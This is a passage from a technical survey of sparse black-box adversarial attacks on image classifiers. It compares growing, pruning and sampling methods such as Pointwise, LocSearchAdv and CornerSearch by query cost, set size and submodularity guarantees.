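Schott and colleagues tested the attack on six MNIST classifiers. Two are ordinary convolutional networks, one of which rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying. A third copies the label of the most similar training image. Madry and colleagues trained the fourth, a network that was then the best-known defence, on adversarial examples that shift each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

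The other two are analysis-by-synthesis (ABS) models, the defence that the paper introduces. An ABS model has a separate image generator for each digit. It searches for the image from each generator that best matches the input, then chooses the digit whose generator gives the best overall fit. The binary version also rounds the input pixels to black or white. To classify an image, an ABS model compares 8,000 random candidates per digit and then refines the best one over 50 steps. This makes it hard to compute useful gradients, but an attack that needs only labels doesn't have to compute them.

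For each image, Schott and colleagues ran Pointwise ten times from different random noise and kept the smallest set of changed pixels. The table's medians are numbers of changed pixels, where an image that the classifier already got wrong counts as 0 and a failed attack counts as infinity. The last two columns give the share of images still classified correctly when the attack may change at most 12 pixels.

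| Classifier | Median, noise only | Median, Pointwise | Accuracy at 12 pixels, noise only | Accuracy at 12 pixels, Pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 44 | 9 | 91% | 19% |
| Ordinary network, binary input | 44 | 11 | 88% | 39% |
| Nearest training image | 161 | 10 | 88% | 34% |
| Madry and colleagues | 13.5 | 4 | 56% | 0% |
| ABS | 182.5 | 22 | 95% | 78% |
| ABS, binary input | 158.5 | 36.5 | 96% | 82% |

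On the ordinary network, the median fell from 44 pixels to 9, a reduction of about 80%. On the other classifiers, it fell by 70% to 94%. Pruning accounts for only part of this, because Pointwise also keeps the best of ten runs. The noise attack also benefited from repetition, though, since the older Foolbox manual lists ten repetitions as its default.

Testing with noise alone would have given a misleading picture of which classifiers are robust. The nearest-image classifier withstood 161 noisy pixels, almost as many as the ABS models, but after pruning, the median number of changed pixels was only 10, about the same as for an ordinary network. This is probably because of how the nearest-image classifier compares images. Suppose the input is close to two training images, a 3 and an 8. Changing a pixel that is black in both moves the input away from both by the same amount, so only pixels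 where the 3 and the 8 differ affect which is closer. Most MNIST pixels belong to the black background, so pruning removes much of the noise.

The network by Madry and colleagues did worst. Changing four pixels or fewer was enough to make it misclassify half of the images, and changing 12 was enough for all of them. It was trained to resist small changes to every pixel, whereas salt-and-pepper noise changes a few pixels by as much as possible. Schott and colleagues conclude that the defence had overfitted to one way of measuring the size of a change.

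The results for the ABS models are harder to interpret, because a large pruned set could mean that the classifier is robust or that the attack missed a smaller set. Schott and colleagues point out that any attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest change that would work. They tried many attacks for other distances, but only Pointwise and plain noise for l0. Taking the better of the two for each image lowered the median for the binary ABS model from 36.5 to 36 and left the other medians unchanged, so the l0 figures come almost entirely from Pointwise.

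The ABS figures also differ between sources. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, list medians of 16.5 pixels for the ABS model and 22 for its binary version, citing Schott and colleagues for both. The 2018 version of Schott and colleagues' paper gives 22 and 36.5. Levine and Feizi cite the 2019 conference version, so the results may have changed between the two. Both sets of figures put the ABS models ahead of the other four classifiers.

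### How close pruning comes to the smallest set

Levine and Feizi compare the median of nine pixels on the ordinary network with a mean of 8.5 for the Carlini–Wagner l0 attack on MNIST, and suggest that the two attacks are about equally effective. The comparison is rough, because one figure is a median and the other a mean, and they come from different papers that attacked different networks. Similar effectiveness would be impressive for an attack that sees only labels, since the Carlini–Wagner attack uses gradients.

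Levine and Feizi's own classifier allows a better check because it comes with a guarantee. It hides all but 45 random pixels of a digit, classifies what is left, repeats this thousands of times and takes a vote. If only a few pixels are changed, they are usually hidden, so they can affect only a limited share of the votes. Levine and Feizi use the size of the winning majority to calculate, with 95% confidence, how many changed pixels the classifier is guaranteed to withstand, and the median is eight.

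They then attacked the classifier with Pointwise, again keeping the best of ten runs, and the median changed set had 31 pixels. The median size of the smallest set is therefore between nine and 31. Pointwise may have found sets more than three times larger than necessary, or the guaranteed minimum may be too low. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the guarantee covers the full test set and the attack covers only 275 images. Each query required 10,000 votes, partly to keep the labels stable, which made a larger test impractical.

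Balkanski and colleagues compared Foolbox's version of Pointwise with a growing attack that uses class probabilities. They used black-and-white images, where the only way to change a pixel is to flip it, so neither attack could gain an advantage by choosing better colours. An attack could flip at most a fifth as many pixels as the character contained. Within this limit, Pointwise fooled a convolutional network on about 85% of handwritten digits and another network on about 98% of handwritten letters. The growing attack succeeded on nearly all the digits and letters and usually changed fewer pixels.

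Pointwise did better on printed words, where it had the highest success rate of the four attacks Balkanski and colleagues tried. They attacked Tesseract, an open-source program that reads text, and counted a success only if it misread a word as another English word. They suggest that the growing attacks struggled because most combinations of letters aren't words, so the closest other English word may differ by several letters.

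## Why do growing and pruning need so many queries?

Growing and pruning attacks add or remove changed pixels one or a few at a time, and every comparison uses a query. Changing one pixel may also alter the effects of the others, so earlier results can quickly become outdated and the attacker has to query the model again.

### The cost of a full greedy scan

The most thorough greedy attack would try every pixel in every candidate colour, keep the single change that lowers the margin the most, and repeat from the new image. With the eight extreme colours, one scan of an image with d pixels takes 8d queries. That is 8,192 for a 32 by 32 image and 401,408 for a 224 by 224 one, and each scan adds only one pixel. If later scans skip the pixels already changed, growing a set of k pixels takes at most

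$$\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} 8(d-j) = 8kd - 4k(k-1)$$

queries. Three pixels on a CIFAR-10 image cost about 24,600, compared with 91 billion for trying every set of three. But LocSearchAdv's successful runs changed 38 pixels on average on CIFAR-10 and 276 when it attacked VGG-19 on ImageNet. Sets of those sizes would take about 306,000 and 110 million queries.

One scan is enough for a linear classifier because the changes don't interact. For neural networks, Croce and Hein considered repeating the scan after every change but rejected the idea as "overly expensive". Their attack, CornerSearch, instead scans once and then tries random combinations of the most promising changes.

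### How LocSearchAdv reduces the cost

After its first round, LocSearchAdv probes only the squares around the five pixels it has just changed. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan count at most 10 × 10 × 5 = 500 probes per round, or 100 for each pixel added. On CIFAR-10, that is about 80 times fewer probes per added pixel than a full scan. The squares contribute little to this reduction because they only halve the number of locations. Testing one colour instead of eight reduces the count by a factor of eight, and changing five pixels per round reduces it by another factor of five. On a 224 by 224 image, the squares cut the number of locations by a factor of 100, and the total reduction is about 4,000-fold.

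The table adds up the probes and the one query per round that checks the label. The last row estimates the number of rounds in a successful run by dividing the average number of changed pixels by five.

| Upper bound on queries | CIFAR-10, Network in Network | ImageNet, VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| First round, probes | 102 | 5,018 |
| Each later round, probes | 500 | 500 |
| All 150 rounds | about 75,000 | about 80,000 |
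| Average successful run | about 3,500 | about 32,000 |

The bound of 500 is slightly too low. The printed formula gives squares of 11 by 11 pixels, which allows 600 probes per round, excluding the five changed pixels. The limit for 150 rounds on CIFAR-10 is therefore about 90,000. Real runs should usually need fewer queries than either figure, because the squares overlap, some extend past the edge of the image, and the attack skips pixels it changed in the last 30 rounds. The VGG-19 estimate is the less certain of the two, because over 55 rounds the attack can return to pixels it changed early on and so may take more rounds than the number of changed pixels suggests.

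Failed runs use the most queries because they go through all 150 rounds. On VGG-19, LocSearchAdv failed on 52% of the correctly classified images. Including those failures raises the average number of queries from about 32,000 to about 57,000.

### The best and worst cases for pruning

Pointwise spends one query on each restoration it tests, so a pass costs as many queries as there are pixels still changed. Suppose the attack starts with n changed pixels and ends with m. At best, the first pass restores everything that can go, and a second pass confirms that the other m pixels must stay. The total is n + m. At worst, each pass restores a single pixel, and the total is

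$$n+(n-1)+\dots+m = \frac{n(n+1)-m(m-1)}{2},$$

which grows with the square of n.

The earlier example with pixels A, B, C and D was a worst case, in which the attack needed 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 queries to go from four changed pixels to two. If it had tested C first and D second, it would have restored both in the first pass and finished after 4 + 2 = 6 queries.

The order can matter this much at any size. For example, a classifier might give the wrong label only while the changed pixels are numbers 1 to k on a fixed list, for some k of at least m. The attack can then restore only the last pixel in the run without losing the wrong label. If it tests the pixels from number 1 upwards, it restores one per pass and reaches the worst case. If it tests them from the other end, it needs n + m queries. This classifier is artificial, and the total for a trained network will fall somewhere between the two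 formulas.

For the ordinary MNIST network, Schott and colleagues found a median of 44 changed pixels before pruning and nine after. Pruning an image with those counts would take between 53 and 954 queries. Ten runs, each starting from different noise, would take about ten times as many, plus the queries needed to find the noise.

A dense start, in which every pixel differs from the original, costs far more.

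| Image | What each query restores | Queries for one pass | Worst case over all passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 by 28, grey | one pixel | 784 | 308,000 |
| 32 by 32, colour | one pixel | 1,024 | 525,000 |
| 32 by 32, colour | one channel value | 3,072 | 4.7 million |
| 224 by 224, colour | one pixel | 50,176 | 1.3 billion |
| 224 by 224, colour | one channel value | 150,528 | 11.3 billion |

The channel rows apply to Foolbox and MindSpore. MindSpore also restarts after every successful restoration, which adds queries. If nine of 44 changed values must always stay changed and the other 35 can always be restored, restarting takes about 73 queries on average, compared with 53 for complete passes.

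MindSpore's second stage uses up to 11 queries on each value it tries. Ten of them are for the binary search, which doesn't reduce the number of changed pixels. The software's query count leaves out three more queries per image, which it uses only for logging.

All these totals are based on each query restoring one pixel or one value. *RLGPA* also uses one query per attempt, but each attempt can restore a whole group.

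### Queries, waiting time and steps in sequence

A graphics processor can classify many images at once, so the number of queries alone doesn't determine how long an attack takes. The attacker can send all the images in a greedy scan as one batch, because none of them depends on the answer to another. But each scan starts from the image that the previous scan produced, so the scans have to run one after another. Adding 20 pixels therefore takes 20 scans in sequence, even with unlimited hardware.

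Pointwise is much harder to run in batches, because each label determines the image that the attack tests next.

| Attack on a 224 by 224 image | Queries | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Full greedy scan, per added pixel | 401,408 | 1 |
| LocSearchAdv, 150 rounds | up to about 80,000 | up to 300 |
| Pointwise, one pass from a dense start | 50,176 | 50,176 |

(LocSearchAdv takes two steps per round, a batch of probes and then a check of the new image.)

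An attacker could instead test all the remaining restorations against the current image in one batch. But the results hold only for that image, and two pixels that are each safe to restore alone may not be safe to restore together, so the attacker can be sure of only one restoration per batch. Pruning from n pixels to m this way still takes at least n − m steps and uses many more queries. Batching helps most in the final pass, where no restoration succeeds, so every test uses the same image.

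A pass of Pointwise can thus be slower than a greedy scan that uses eight times as many queries. Suppose a processor takes 5 milliseconds for a single image and 100 milliseconds for a batch of 500. The pass, which queries one image at a time, then takes about 250 seconds, compared with about 80 for the batched scan.

Croce and Hein's measurements on CIFAR-10 fit this pattern. CornerSearch averaged 3.6 seconds per image, although its opening scan alone takes 8,192 queries, while ten runs of Pointwise averaged 22 seconds. Croce and Hein attribute CornerSearch's speed advantage over evolutionary attacks to batching. Its times are less directly comparable with Pointwise's, because the attacks ran on different software and Pointwise had ten runs.

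Computation on the attacker's own computer adds time but not queries. In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared their pixel-by-pixel attack with GFCS, which uses gradients from a substitute network to guide its queries. On an ImageNet network, GreedyPixel averaged 13,152 queries and 26.1 seconds per image. GFCS used slightly fewer queries, 12,217, but took 259.1 seconds.

Papers also report iterations, which are not the same as queries. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) notes that preparing one new candidate can take several queries, so an attack may run for fewer iterations than its query budget suggests. *STROKE* (2026), an attack that covers small parts of an image, treats success, queries and running time as separate measures, but says query efficiency is often the main bottleneck for black-box attacks.

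In 2016, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan timed LocSearchAdv, running each attack on a single graphics processor. A successful attack took 0.68 seconds on average for Network in Network on CIFAR-10 and 73.64 seconds for VGG-19 on ImageNet. Much of that difference comes from the network. VGG CNN-S, a smaller network attacked on ImageNet images of the same size, took 12.72 seconds. Attacks on VGG-19 changed 1.3 times as many pixels but took 5.8 times as long. The fast gradient sign method, which ran through the same list of labels on both networks, also took about five times as long on VGG-19. Faster processors have made these times obsolete, but the algorithm still needs the same number of queries.

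### Why larger images, more classes and chosen targets cost more

Growing takes more queries on a larger image because there are more locations to scan and because attacks have needed to change more pixels to flip the label. A 224 by 224 image has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, but repeated scans take an estimated 110 million queries, about 360 times the 306,000 for CIFAR-10. For pruning from a dense start, the worst-case number of queries grows about 2,400-fold, the square of 49.

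Wang and colleagues' results under a limit of 20,000 queries show this effect. GreedyPixel visits one pixel at a time and tries eight changes at each, so the limit allows 2,500 pixel visits. That is enough for more than two full passes over a CIFAR-10 image but covers only 5% of a 224 by 224 ImageNet image. With each channel allowed to change by at most 4/255, the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image and on 60% of the ImageNet images. The networks differed between the two datasets, but Wang and colleagues also attribute the lower success on ImageNet to the limited number of pixels the attack could reach.

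An attack that treats each class separately needs more queries when there are more classes. CornerSearch, for example, builds 1,000 candidate images per class for every set size it tries, which comes to 10,000 for CIFAR-10 and would be a million for all of ImageNet. Croce and Hein tested it on a version of ImageNet grouped into nine classes. More classes don't necessarily make an untargeted attack harder, though. They may even make it easier, since ImageNet's 1,000 classes include many similar dog breeds and a small change may be enough to get a wrong label.

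An attacker who wants a separate adversarial example for every wrong label can use the first greedy scan for all of them, because each query returns the scores of all classes. After that, the searches change different pixels, so each needs its own scans.

Targeted attacks also need to change more pixels than untargeted ones. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed 48 pixels when untargeted and 5,200 when the target was the least likely class. If a greedy attack needed the same increase, it would run about 108 times as many scans. A decision-based pruning attack that starts from a 224 by 224 photograph of the target class has up to 50,176 pixels to test in its first pass, compared with about 1,000 if it starts from the original image with noise in 2% of its pixels.

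An attack also takes longer when its goal is stricter. On CIFAR-10, LocSearchAdv's average time rose from 0.58 to 1.92 seconds when Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan required it to push the true class out of the network's top four predictions, instead of only out of first place.

### What query limits mean for an attacker

*SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), lists three things that can restrict queries: limits on how fast a service accepts them, charges, and the attacker's wish to avoid suspicion. None of these applies if the attacker has the model on their own hardware but can't read its parameters, for example because it runs inside an encrypted part of the processor. The attacker can then make as many queries as they like, and the main drawback is the wait.

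Suppose an online service charges $1 per 1,000 queries and accepts ten queries per second. A full greedy scan of a 224 by 224 image then costs about $400 and takes 11 hours for each added pixel. A complete 150-round run of LocSearchAdv costs up to $80 and takes a little over two hours. One pass of Pointwise from a dense start costs $50 and takes 84 minutes, and the attacker may need many passes.

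Growing and pruning attacks also send long series of images that differ from one another by only one or a few pixels. A service that compares incoming images could detect the attack well before it finishes. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan themselves suggest analysing the queries as a possible defence against LocSearchAdv.

Attacks that may change the whole image need far fewer queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence against score-based attacks, puts the number at dozens for the strongest score-based attacks and thousands for decision-based ones. However, *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) describes a decision-based attack, SurFree, that needs 500 queries or fewer. One pass of Pointwise from a dense 224 by 224 start takes 100 times as many. Unlike Pointwise, SurFree doesn't have to find out which individual pixels it can leave unchanged.

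An attacker can't grow or prune the set of changed pixels without querying the target. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives the need for repeated queries as the reason for transfer attacks, which build the adversarial example on a different network and rely on it also fooling the target.

If a growing attack runs out of queries, the classifier still labels its image correctly, so the attacker has nothing usable. A pruning attack has an adversarial example from its first stage onward and can stop at any time, but the set of changed pixels may still be very large. In *RLGPA*'s targeted tests on CIFAR-10, Pointwise never got down to changing 1% of the channel values within the query budget.

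## Why do growing and pruning get stuck on sets that are too large?

Even with unlimited queries, growing and pruning attacks can change far more pixels than necessary because they evaluate each pixel by its effect on the current image and rarely reverse a choice. That effect can depend on which other pixels have changed, so an attack may keep a pixel it no longer needs or reject one that would later matter a great deal.

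### When growing starts with the wrong pixel

Suppose the clean image has a margin of 10 and only pixels A, B and C matter, each with one new colour to try. Changing A lowers the margin by 4, whatever else has changed. Changing B or C alone lowers it by 3, but changing both lowers it by 11.

| Changed pixels | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | true |
| A | 6 | true |
| B, or C | 7 | true |
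| A and B, or A and C | 3 | true |
| B and C | −1 | wrong |
| A, B and C | −5 | wrong |

A greedy attack changes A first because that lowers the margin to 6, the lowest it can reach with one pixel. It then changes B or C, which brings the margin to 3, and then changes the other. It ends with three changed pixels, although changing only B and C would have been enough.

A pruning pass at the end corrects this mistake. Restoring A leaves the margin at −1, so A can be dropped from the set, while restoring B or C brings back the true label. LocSearchAdv has no such pass. Its successful runs on CIFAR-10 changed 38 pixels on average, so testing each one once would add about 38 queries to the roughly 3,500 used to grow the set.

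But pruning can't correct every mistake. If two more pixels, P and Q, each lower the margin by 3.5 whatever else has changed, the greedy attack changes A, P and Q, and the margin falls from 10 to 6, then 2.5, then −1. Restoring A would raise it to 3, and restoring P or Q would raise it to 2.5. The set is therefore irreducible, even though the attack never tried changing B and C together.

Growing does even worse if B and C have no effect alone but still lower the margin by 11 together. If we again leave out P and Q, then once the attack has changed A, changing any other single pixel does not lower the margin further. An attack that accepts only improvements stops there, with a margin of 6 and no adversarial example.

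An attack that adds another pixel anyway has no basis for choosing B or C over the other 1,021 unchanged pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. If it picks at random, it takes about 341 picks on average to reach one of them, and the next scan then finds the other. By that point the attack has changed about 343 pixels, although a pruning pass could reduce them to two. In a trained network, the attack may take even longer to reach B or C, because it will choose any pixel that lowers the margin, even by 0.01, over one that doesn't lower it at all.

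### When pruning restores the wrong pixel

A different classifier might give the wrong label if A and B are both changed, or if C, D and E are all changed. A pruning attack starts with all five pixels changed. The label stays wrong whichever pixel the attack restores first, because one of the two groups is still fully changed.

The outcome depends on which pixel the attack restores first. If it restores A, the wrong label then depends on C, D and E, so the attack can also restore B but must keep the other three. If it restores C first, it can also restore D and E, and it ends with only A and B.

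Both final sets are irreducible, and the attacker can't tell from the labels that a smaller set exists. To get from C, D and E to the smaller set of A and B, the attacker would have to change A and B again before restoring the other three. A pruning attack never does this, because it never adds pixels to the changed set.

If the attack tests the pixels in random order, it has a 2/5 chance of starting with A or B and so ending with three pixels. If it runs ten times with independent random orders and keeps the smallest result, the chance that all ten runs miss the pair is (2/5)¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000.

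Restarts help less when the classifier can be fooled in many ways. Suppose there is still one pair that works, but also m groups of three, with no pixels in common and all of them changed at the start. Restoring any pixel breaks its group, and the last complete group is the one that survives. The pair survives with probability

$$\prod_{j=1}^{m}\frac{3j}{3j+2}.$$

| Groups of three | One run finds the pair | Ten runs all miss it |
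|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 18% | 13% |
| 100 | 4% | 65% |

The pair is more likely to survive than any particular group of three, because it has fewer pixels for the attack to restore. But there are so many groups of three that the attack is more likely to end with one of them than with the pair.

Pointwise also starts each run from different noise. This can help because pruning only returns pixels from the starting set, and the previous noise may have left A or B unchanged. But on an MNIST digit, 44 random pixels include a particular pair only 0.3% of the time. A dense start includes every pixel, though it gives each one only one new colour.

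Schott and colleagues report only the best of ten Pointwise runs, so it isn't clear how much the restarts contributed. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tests restarts in a white-box search that swaps changed pixels for unchanged ones. On CIFAR-10, two short runs from different random starts together fooled the network on more images than one long run in nine of 13 tests, on fewer in three and on the same number in one. The two short runs also used about 13% less computation. These results are consistent with single runs tending to get stuck, but the advantage was never more than 1.4 percentage points.

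Pruning one pixel at a time can also miss a restoration that works only for a pair, such as the neighbouring pixels in the earlier example. Suppose an attack has changed three pixels, A, B and C, and the margin is −1. Restoring B or C alone raises the margin to 2, but restoring both raises it only to −0.5. If the attack can't restore A either, it stops with three changed pixels, although changing only A would be enough.

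Testing every pair of changed pixels would find this solution. For n pixels, this takes n(n − 1)/2 queries, which is 36 for a set of nine and 946 for a set of 44. An attacker can easily make that many queries at the end of a run, but testing every pair from a dense start on a 224 by 224 image would take about 1.3 billion.

### When greedy growth comes close to the best result

Greedy growth has a guarantee if the benefit of changing a pixel never increases as other pixels change. Fix one new colour for each pixel, and let F(S) be the amount by which changing the pixels in S lowers the margin. Adding pixel e to S then gains

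$$\Delta(e\mid S)=F(S\cup\{e\})-F(S).$$

F is submodular if, whenever T contains S and e is outside T,

$$\Delta(e\mid S)\ge\Delta(e\mid T).$$

This is a precise form of diminishing returns. F is also monotone if changing another pixel never makes F smaller.

For functions with both properties, greedily picking k elements achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value that any k elements can reach. Moon, An and Song (2019) cite this classical result in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*.

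The proof is short. Let S* be the best set of k pixels and S_t the greedy set after t steps. Because of diminishing returns, adding all of S* to S_t gains no more than the sum of what its pixels would gain one at a time. None of those gains exceeds the gain of the pixel that the greedy attack adds next, so

$$F(S^*)-F(S_t)\le\sum_{e\in S^*}\Delta(e\mid S_t)\le k\,[F(S_{t+1})-F(S_t)].$$

Each step therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap is left, which is always less than 1/e.

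The 63% refers to the reduction in margin, but the same argument also limits the number of pixels greedy growth needs. Suppose the margin is 10 and the best two pixels lower it by 11. The gap between 11 and the reduction achieved so far at least halves with each greedy step, from 11 to at most 5.5, 2.75, 1.38 and 0.69. The label flips once this gap is below 1, so greedy growth needs at most four pixels when two would be enough.

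A network's margin doesn't have to show diminishing returns. In the growing example, the gain from changing C rises from 3 to 8 once B has changed. A single ReLU unit is enough to produce this effect. If all three pixels start black (0) and turn white (1), the margins in the example follow from

$$m=10-4x_A-3x_B-3x_C-5\max(0,\;x_B+x_C-1).$$

The last term is zero unless both B and C are white. Trained networks may contain many units that respond only when several pixels fit a pattern. Changing a pixel can also raise the margin, and then F isn't monotone either.

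The vertex-cover network does have diminishing returns. Turning a pixel white covers the edges at that point, but as more pixels turn white, fewer of those edges are left to cover. In the example with one hub and 20 outer points, a growing attack that can see the total score turns the hub white first and is finished. A pruning attack that starts with all 21 pixels white and happens to test the hub first removes it and ends with the 20 outer pixels.

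Moon and colleagues use a two-pixel example to show that their attack objective, the classifier's loss (the negative logarithm of the true class's probability), isn't submodular. Changing the second pixel raises the loss by 0.57 on its own but by 1.43 after the first has changed. However, the classifier in the example is linear, and each change lowers its margin by 2, from 2 to 0 to −2. The increasing gain comes entirely from the shape of the loss function, so the example doesn't show that pixels interact in the margin.

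Attacks on text classifiers, which replace words instead of pixels, provide examples of both kinds. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proves that the attack objective is submodular for some neural networks under a simplifying assumption. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) gives an example where the objective is not submodular, using BERT, a widely used language model, trained to classify film reviews.

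### What alternating insertion and deletion gained

An obvious remedy for a bad early choice is to let the attack undo it. Moon and colleagues do this by alternating between insertion and deletion, but they measure a change by how far each value moves instead of by how many pixels change. Their attack may alter every value in the image by up to ε, which was 8 on the 0–255 scale for CIFAR-10, and it moves each value either up or down by exactly ε. The set S contains the values that go up, so inserting or deleting an element reverses the direction of one change without affecting the number of changed pixels.

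The insertion stage adds elements to S as long as each addition raises the loss, and the deletion stage removes elements as long as each removal raises the loss. If the attack repeats the two stages until neither changes S, it reaches a local optimum, where no single insertion or deletion would raise the loss. This is true even if the objective isn't submodular.

The guaranteed quality of that local optimum does depend on submodularity. If the objective is submodular and never negative, either S or its complement (the values that go down) achieves at least a third of the best possible loss. Otherwise, the bound shrinks according to how much more two elements can gain together than separately. This excess is 5 for B and C in the growing example. The bound multiplies it by a number that grows with the square of the number of values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and if S and the best set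 overlap about as much as two random halves would, the multiplier is about 2.4 million. The guarantee is then useless unless interactions are extremely small.

Greedy selection worked well in practice, even though it had no useful guarantee. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, Moon and colleagues compared it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box attack that takes repeated gradient steps. Greedy insertion alone reached about the same loss as PGD. Alternating insertion with deletion, which can undo earlier choices, reached only a slightly higher loss.

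The complete attack did better than other black-box attacks. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, it succeeded on 48.0% of images with an average of 1,261 queries. Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients from queries, succeeded on 38.6% with an average of 1,877. On ImageNet, the complete attack succeeded on 98.5% of images and Bandits on 94.9%. But deletion can't be credited with all of these gains, because the attack also starts with large blocks of pixels and splits them into smaller ones only if necessary. To save queries, it runs one insertion pass and one deletion pass on each batch of blocks.

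It saves more queries by assuming diminishing returns. After each insertion, it treats the old gains as upper limits and rechecks only the most promising element instead of measuring every gain again. It stops inserting when the best remaining gain is no longer positive. In the growing example where B and C do nothing alone, this rule would never try them together.

These results may not carry over to sparse attacks. When each value changes by only 8 out of 255, a network's response is likely to be close to linear, so the effects of separate changes roughly add up. A sparse attack can turn a black pixel white, and the effect of a change that large can depend much more on which other pixels have changed.

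### Do early mistakes explain the large sets?

Croce and Hein argue that attacks that build on their own earlier steps can get stuck if those steps were poor. They present CornerSearch as a way to avoid this because it samples combinations independently of one another. The examples above show that attacks can get stuck in this way, but it is harder to tell whether this explains the large sets that actual attacks return.

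Their main comparison uses a Network in Network model for each dataset. The table gives the average number of changed pixels in successful attacks.

| Attack | Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LocSearchAdv | growing, black-box | 17.6 | 38.4 |
| JSMA | growing, white-box | 83.9 | 54.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner | pruning, white-box | 46.0 | 16.6 |
| Pointwise, best of ten | pruning, black-box | 8.8 | 4.6 |
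| CornerSearch | sampling, black-box | 9.2 | 2.8 |

Many of these sets are larger than necessary. On the same CIFAR-10 network, the Carlini–Wagner attack changed six times as many pixels as CornerSearch, and JSMA changed 20 times as many.

However, the attacks differ in too many ways for the table to show that early mistakes are responsible. LocSearchAdv adds five pixels at a time, while CornerSearch needed only two for at least half of the CIFAR-10 images. LocSearchAdv and JSMA also change each pixel by a fixed rule instead of choosing the best of eight extreme colours, as CornerSearch does. The LocSearchAdv figures also come from a separately trained network.

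A fairer test would give a greedy attack the same eight colours and let it scan the image again after every added pixel. Croce and Hein didn't run this test because it would take too many queries. But for the small sets typical of CIFAR-10, full scans take about as many queries as CornerSearch. Growing a set of three pixels takes roughly 24,600 queries, and CornerSearch has used up to 28,200 by the time it has tried sets of three.

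Pruning can end with a small set of changed pixels, as it did for Pointwise. Its median on CIFAR-10 was three pixels, compared with two for CornerSearch, even though Pointwise uses only labels. On MNIST the medians were eight for Pointwise and seven for CornerSearch.

Pointwise did much worse on the harder images. Croce and Hein also measured how many images other networks still classified correctly when an attack could change at most ten pixels. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 15.2% of images correctly after Pointwise and 2.2% after CornerSearch. So for at least 13% of the images, changing ten or fewer pixels could fool the network, but all ten runs of Pointwise failed to find such a change. On a network trained to resist barely visible sparse changes, the gap between the two attacks was 36 percentage points.

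Pointwise therefore gets stuck fairly often on sets that are too large. One possible reason is that it restores pixels in an unlucky order. The noise may also have left out a pixel that a smaller set needed, or given it the wrong colour.

CornerSearch samples each combination independently, so a bad combination doesn't affect later ones, but a misleading first ranking can still make it miss combinations that work. It builds its combinations from the 100 single-pixel changes that worked best individually. If B and C do nothing alone, they are unlikely to be among those 100, and the attack will then never try them together.

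*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tests a more extreme example of early commitment, GreedyPixel, which ranks the pixels by their gradients on the original image and never revises that order. With a limit of five pixels on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, GreedyPixel left 61.1% of images correctly classified, while Sparse-RS, which can replace pixels it has already chosen, left 6.8%. This supports Croce and Hein's argument, but GreedyPixel, unlike LocSearchAdv, commits to all its locations before trying any of them.

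How much early mistakes matter depends on how strongly pixels interact. If each pixel's effect did not depend on which others were changed, choosing the most effective pixels first would always give the smallest set. *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where this fails, in which two changed pixels have little direct effect but together form part of a curve that fools the network.

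They measure such interactions with Shapley values, which average a pixel's gain over every order in which the attacker could change the pixels. They subtract the Shapley values of a group's members from the Shapley value of the group as a whole. For B and C in the growing example, this gives 11 − (5.5 + 5.5) = 0, because each pixel's own value already includes half of the extra joint effect. A different measure, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020), uses each pixel's gain when its partner is left unchanged. This gives 11 − (3 + 3) = 5, the joint effect that a greedy attack overlooks.

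Using that measure, the 2020 paper found that pixels interact more in the output of a multi-step attack than in random noise of the same size. Successful attacks therefore seem to depend partly on interactions between pixels. But these attacks changed the whole image slightly, so the result doesn't show how often a sparse attack would overlook a useful pair.

There is also evidence that interactions are usually weak. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found a correlation of 0.95 to 1.00 between the effect of swapping two pixels and the sum of their separate effects. There could still be a few pairs like B and C, and one such pair may make a much smaller set possible. But if most effects nearly add up, a greedy attack with a good choice of colours should usually waste a few pixels, not dozens. LocSearchAdv's average of 38 pixels on CIFAR-10 is then probably due more to how it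 changes pixels than to an unlucky start.

Measuring the waste directly requires knowing the size of the smallest set. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that can find this size for small networks and small sets. The program tries to prove that no change to at most a given number of pixels, in any colours, can flip the label. It first calculates a lower bound on the margin over a large collection of possible changes. If the bound is positive, none of those changes flips the label. Otherwise, the program splits the collection into cases according to which pixels change, and calculates a tighter bound for each. If the bound still isn't positive once all the pixel locations are fixed, the program passes the case to an exact solver.

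A 28 by 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, but one positive bound can rule out a huge number of them at once. With a limit of five pixels, the program completed the proof for 87.2% of candidate cases on fully connected networks, in an average of 75 seconds, and for 85.9% on convolutional networks, in an average of 151 seconds. If an attack returns six pixels and the program proves that five are never enough, six is the minimum. Running both on the same images would show how often growing and pruning attacks stop too early, and how many extra pixels they change when they do.

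## Have later attacks made growing work better?

Later growing attacks need far fewer queries to add a pixel. On a 224 by 224 image, some need about ten, compared with roughly 400,000 for a full greedy scan. Early mistakes remain more of a problem, because most of these attacks still can't restore a changed pixel that is no longer needed.

### Scanning fewer pixels in black-and-white images

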